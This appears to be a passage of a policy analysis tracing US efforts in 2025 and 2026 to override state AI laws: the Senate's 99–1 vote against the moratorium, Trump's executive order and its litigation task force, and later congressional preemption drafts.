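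That condition probably undid the exemption for the law Blackburn most wanted to protect. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies and so burdens them disproportionately. If a Nashville singer sued a company for cloning her voice, the company could argue that the moratorium blocked the law, and a court would have to decide how much burden was too much. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* raised the opposite concern, that states would use the exemption for general laws to regulate AI under another name, and both readings suggest the compromise would have led to years of lawsuits.

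Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening. In a statement that POLITICO published that night, she said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She didn't explain further when POLITICO asked why the deal had collapsed, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. She then joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium, which the Senate passed after 4 a.m. on 1 July.

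POLITICO reported that "a visibly frustrated Cruz blamed outside interests for the deal collapsing" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in the Associated Press article *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he blamed China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the many Republican officials who had opposed him. Cruz also said that Trump had called the deal "terrific" and that it would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stuck with it.

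News organisations disagreed about who was responsible for the ban's defeat. Axios credited a broad coalition of advocacy groups and state officials, and said that tying the ban to broadband money "backfired" because it gave them a second reason to object. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) emphasised the role of conservatives who had been wearing down Republican support for weeks.

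In *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, The Verge gave most of the credit for defeating the ban to the activist Mike Davis and the podcaster Steve Bannon. Nguyen reports that Davis called Bannon at 8 a.m. on Monday and persuaded him to give the issue an hour of his show. Bannon then phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. Davis said 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times, and he also urged the White House to stay quiet. Lobbyists expected Trump to endorse the deal at about 1 a.m., but he never did.

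Bannon and Davis had an obvious interest in telling the story this way, and Blackburn's office denied that Bannon had changed her mind. Still, Republican staffers and technology lobbyists, some of them on the losing side, told Nguyen that the two men were responsible. The accounts are mostly compatible if they describe different stages. Weeks of opposition from governors and advocacy groups had made the deal easy to abandon by the time Monday's pressure made it risky to keep. Blackburn probably didn't need much persuading, since she had signed a letter against the ban only five days earlier.

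In that sentence, POLITICO repeated Cruz's explanation without testing it. Its earlier item, on 26 June, was more useful because it reported that Davis's group, the Article III Project, was backing the Republican rebels.

### What 99–1 measures

The amendment needed 51 votes, since a tie wouldn't have been enough. All 47 Democrats voted for it, and Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul brought the total to 50. Susan Collins of Maine became the 51st supporter at about 10 p.m., which meant the moratorium had almost certainly lost.

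Another 48 Republicans voted to remove it six hours later. A few, such as Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had opposed it for weeks, but Cruz, who wrote the Senate version, also voted to remove it. Once the result was clear, the others had little reason to go on record for a losing measure that so many Republican governors opposed. Cruz acknowledged as much when he said that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (The Hill, quoted in Brodkin, 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

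The only vote against the amendment came from Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill and had just announced his retirement, so his vote isn't clear evidence of support for the ban either.

The 99–1 vote therefore shows that almost no senator wanted to defend this moratorium at four in the morning, but it greatly overstates opposition to preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The House's 215–214 vote overstates support for it, because members were voting on an entire budget and at least one hadn't noticed the ban. The Senate's position on Monday morning, when Cruz seemed to have a narrow majority for a five-year pause, is a better guide. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the ban, also concluded that it failed because of how Cruz had to write it for reconciliation, not because nearly all senators objected to the idea.

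Blackburn didn't reject preemption either. She said Congress shouldn't block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that wrote the original ban, promised to keep trying. Inside Privacy quoted him as saying, "We're still gonna work it."

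## What became of the effort to override state AI laws after the vote?

Ted Cruz voted to strip the moratorium from the budget bill, but eleven weeks later he suggested that a ten-year ban on state AI laws was still possible, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). He was speaking at POLITICO's AI & Tech Summit on 16 September 2025. At the same event, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said the federal government didn't want California setting AI rules for the whole country. Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), also criticised California's rules.

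Cruz's office also published an account of his remarks that week at the POLITICO summit and a similar Axios event. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* promotes his SANDBOX Act, which would let companies ask regulators to waive or modify existing rules, but it leaves out the moratorium, which he had said at the POLITICO summit he wanted.

### The defence bill

Republicans tried again in November with the National Defense Authorization Act, the bill that sets military policy. Congress passes it every year, so lawmakers often try to attach measures that would fail alone. The Byrd rule doesn't apply to the bill, but it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so preemption now required Democratic support.

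On 18 November, Trump endorsed the attempt to override state AI laws. POLITICO reported that Republican leaders were considering combining preemption with rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). Those rules might have addressed the concerns of Marsha Blackburn, who had abandoned her deal with Cruz partly over children's safety. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted language that left states "some role".

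By early December House Republicans had pulled back from the effort. Three Republican senators who had fought the moratorium welcomed the retreat, but Fox News found that they wanted different things. Josh Hawley agreed that Congress should create one standard and proposed starting with a ban on chatbots for minors. Blackburn also wanted a federal framework. Ron Johnson doubted that Congress could write a good one and said the experts advising it had "vested interests". A bill with strong protections for children might therefore have won over Hawley and Blackburn but not Johnson.

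The unnamed person whose doubts POLITICO reported in November was right. The AI policy newsletter Transformer argued in *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* that the industry had used up political capital for little gain and had arguably made Trump look weak.

### The leaked draft

While Congress was still negotiating, POLITICO reported that Trump might act alone. The story relied on four people familiar with the plan and a leaked draft executive order, which three people confirmed was authentic. Townhall's *White House Prepares to Issue Executive Order Limiting State Artificial Intelligence Laws* quotes the story at length.

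Other newsrooms also had the draft order. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* drew on a copy and a separate summary. The Washington Post reviewed a copy that one unnamed person confirmed, according to giga.law's *Trump Administration Drafting Executive Order to Limit State AI Laws*. Transformer published the full text, dated 19 November, and said that The Information, Reuters and Semafor had reported on it earlier. POLITICO was therefore not the first to report on the draft, though it cited more people confirming the document than the Post did. The best confirmation came three weeks later, when Trump signed an order with much the same wording.

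Under the draft, the attorney general would have to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. Its lawyers could argue that a law conflicted with existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, or was otherwise unlawful.

The commerce argument depends on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that courts have inferred from Congress's constitutional power over trade between states. It bars states from discriminating against that trade or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. The argument is far from certain to succeed. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to a California pork law, although most of the affected farms were in other states. Transformer noted that the draft closely resembled a September proposal by Andreessen Horowitz,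 a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

The draft also threatened states' federal funding. States with AI laws on a Commerce Department list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" money, what remains of a state's broadband grant after it has paid for the networks. Every other agency would check whether it could attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. If Tennessee connected everyone for half of its $813 million, for example, the other half would be at risk. Cruz's June version of the moratorium had threatened the whole amount. In its *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*, the advocacy group Public Citizen couldn't estimate the cost to states, partly because the administration hadn't yet approved any state's final plan for the deployment money. The group expected states to sue over the conditions.

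Axios warned its readers that the order was "in flux" and might change.

### What changed before Trump signed

Trump signed the order on 11 December. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the draft's nine sections in the same order. These are the main differences.

| Subject | Draft of 19 November | Order of 11 December |
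|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
| State laws criticised | California's disclosure law and Colorado's AI Act | Colorado's AI Act only |
| Task force's targets | State AI laws | State AI laws "inconsistent with" the order's policy |
| Commerce Department's list | Laws that conflict with the policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict with the policy; may also name laws that promote innovation |
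| States that lose leftover broadband money | Those with laws on the list | Those with "onerous" laws on the list |
| Conditions on other grants | A state agrees not to enforce its law in any year it gets the money | A state agrees not to enforce its law during the grant's performance period |
| Proposal for Congress | Preempts conflicting state laws, with no exemptions | Exempts child safety, data centres (apart from general permitting reforms), states' own use of AI, and other topics to be decided |

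Several of the changes matter less than they seem to. The signed order no longer names California, but it still directs the Commerce Department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and California's law is mainly about disclosure. The order adds the word "onerous" without defining it, so the word hardly limits which laws the department can list. The task force can now challenge only laws inconsistent with the order's policy, but that policy is "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" framework, and nearly any rule that costs a developer money could be inconsistent with it.

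The purpose section changed more in tone. The draft blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning people who stir up fear to get rules that suit them. Trump dropped that line and added that a national framework should protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyright and safeguard communities. The new list addresses nearly all of Blackburn's complaint about "kids, creators, and conservatives".

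The exemptions are the biggest change. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2025) attributed them to intense pressure from Republican-led states such as Florida. Another firm, Morrison Foerster (2025), wrote that the White House delayed the draft after it appeared in the news and many members of Congress, including Republicans, objected. So POLITICO's sources may have been right at the time to expect a signing on 21 November. News of the draft gave opponents time to organise, so the coverage may have helped to delay the signing.

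The exemptions apply only to the proposal for Congress, not to the task force or the funding conditions. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, predicted that officials would nevertheless treat them as general policy. Dozens of states had outlawed AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. She expected the administration to leave those laws alone because they mostly punish the person who makes the image rather than the AI company, because suing over child protection would be politically disastrous, and because the government had too few staff to challenge every state law.

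### Why the order could not cancel a state law

On the morning after Trump signed, every state AI law was still in force. *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) had quoted Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying of the draft, "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop." Public Citizen's main objections to the draft also apply to the signed order. The Justice Department could already sue states, so the task force gives it no new authority, and a judge still has to agree that a law is invalid. The Commerce Department's list has no legal effect by itself. The FCC must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, but Public Citizen pointed out that the draft cited no statute giving the FCC power over the AI industry, and the signed order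 doesn't cite one either.

Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". Suppose the Denver employer's hiring software gives older applicants lower scores, and the company that makes it adjusts the scores to comply with Colorado's AI Act. The administration could argue that the original scores were truthful and the adjusted ones deceptive, so Colorado was requiring what federal law forbids. But a hiring score is a prediction of how someone will do in a job. It may be wrong for older applicants in particular, and in that case the adjustment makes it more accurate. Public Citizen also found it unclear whether the commission's statement would claim to override state laws or only give its opinion.

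An order like this can still deter legislators, who may drop a bill if they expect a federal lawsuit and the loss of a grant, even if the state would probably win in court. Public Citizen thought deterrence was part of the task force's purpose.

### The administration's campaign against state laws in 2026

The White House used the order, asked Congress to act, and also put direct political pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026).

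Colorado was the obvious first target because it was the only state the order criticised by name, and the Justice Department intervened in court against its AI Act. The state has since repealed the act, but the administration singled it out again in a July proposal aimed at state AI laws, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). A repealed law is a poor test of the administration's legal theories because courts usually dismiss challenges to laws that are no longer in force.

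In August the Justice Department opposed a state law that was harder to criticise in public, Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude images. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to overturn the ban, and the department filed a statement of interest supporting the company, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a filing gives the judge the government's views without making the government a party to the case.

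Pfefferkorn expected the administration to spare laws that punish users for making abusive images, and she had noticed that a few states were starting to target the companies that provide the tools. Minnesota's ban targeted those providers, and the department sided with the company in its filing. That doesn't disprove her prediction, but it shows how narrow the protection for state laws is.

The Justice Department now has two AI task forces with easily confused names. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes one, announced in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with the White House's new "super intelligence" group. The other, the AI Litigation Task Force, was assigned only to challenge state laws under the December order.

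States kept legislating despite these efforts. By June 2026 California, New York and Illinois had all passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced models, and Republican legislators in several states were working on AI bills of their own.

### The bills in Congress

In March 2026 the White House published a framework for the national law that Trump's order had called for. *Trump's Partisan AI Pitch Stalls in Congress as Democrats Pull Back*, a short summary by Tech and Business, cites POLITICO as reporting that the push then began to stall as important Democrats grew sceptical and withdrew support. Without Democrats, the administration couldn't reach 60 votes in the Senate. Blackburn had meanwhile released her own bill, which MultiState called the first actual text for a federal AI framework. It covers child safety, consumer protection, platforms' liability and intellectual property.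 The White House later resumed talks with her.

The most detailed attempt came from the House. On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. That morning, before the release, POLITICO published *Congress set to unveil AI draft that would preempt state laws* (Wendler, Bordelon and colleagues, 2026), which cited more than a dozen people familiar with the draft and called it the "last realistic chance" for federal rules before the midterm elections.

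POLITICO got the timing right, unlike in its reports on the two leaked executive orders. The timing was easier to predict here because the sponsors wanted publicity and confirmed their plans in an opinion article later that morning. The unnamed sources were more useful on the negotiations. POLITICO reported that the two sides had argued over how long to suspend state laws and whether federal vetting of models should be compulsory, and that state legislators in Massachusetts and New York had warned Trahan against the deal.

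The draft preempts state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but only for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that states could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. So a state could keep a rule against employers using discriminatory hiring software, which the 2025 moratorium would have blocked. California would lose its requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data and part of a law on watermarking AI content.

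Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three states' safety laws. Roll Call pointed out that the text makes no distinction between that and preempting them. There is a practical difference from the moratorium, though, because this time Congress would put its own rules in place of the ones it removed:

- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.
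- Outside auditors would check that developers followed their plans, and state attorneys general could help to enforce the standards.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. A full year at that rate would come to $365 million, which is most of the revenue of a company just above the threshold but a small expense for Google.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would get a basis in law for the first time and $300 million over three years.

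Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer go further than the federal rules when new harms appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it offered too little protection to justify overriding the states. Supporters could reply that a three-year limit gives Congress a reason to keep the rules up to date. Opponents have some reason to doubt that Congress would do so, given its record on privacy.

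Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft, and the party was divided between those who wanted a compromise and those who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). WLF (2026), a publication of the pro-business Washington Legal Foundation, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three federal branches involved.

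POLITICO's "last realistic chance" assessment proved accurate. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but had no quick way to do it. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to *Dumbfounds us all* (News From The States, 2026).

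### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will take over in January 2027. *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (Reuters, via AsiaOne, 2026) describes plans that would mostly add federal rules. Trahan intends to propose that independent experts test leading models against safety standards, and that the law make clear when companies are liable for harm their systems cause. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, included consumers' electricity bills among his priorities. Reuters did not list preemption among the Democrats' plans.

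The effort to override state laws could still return as part of a deal, because AI companies may accept federal testing in exchange for relief from those laws, much as the June draft proposed. Trump is also an obstacle to such a deal, since he wants preemption but has repeatedly rejected mandatory rules for AI. On 6 November he said he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI, but did not explain how.

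Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by Trump. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could instead put AI rules into the routine bills that Congress has to pass every year, the same method Republicans tried in 2025 to override state AI laws.
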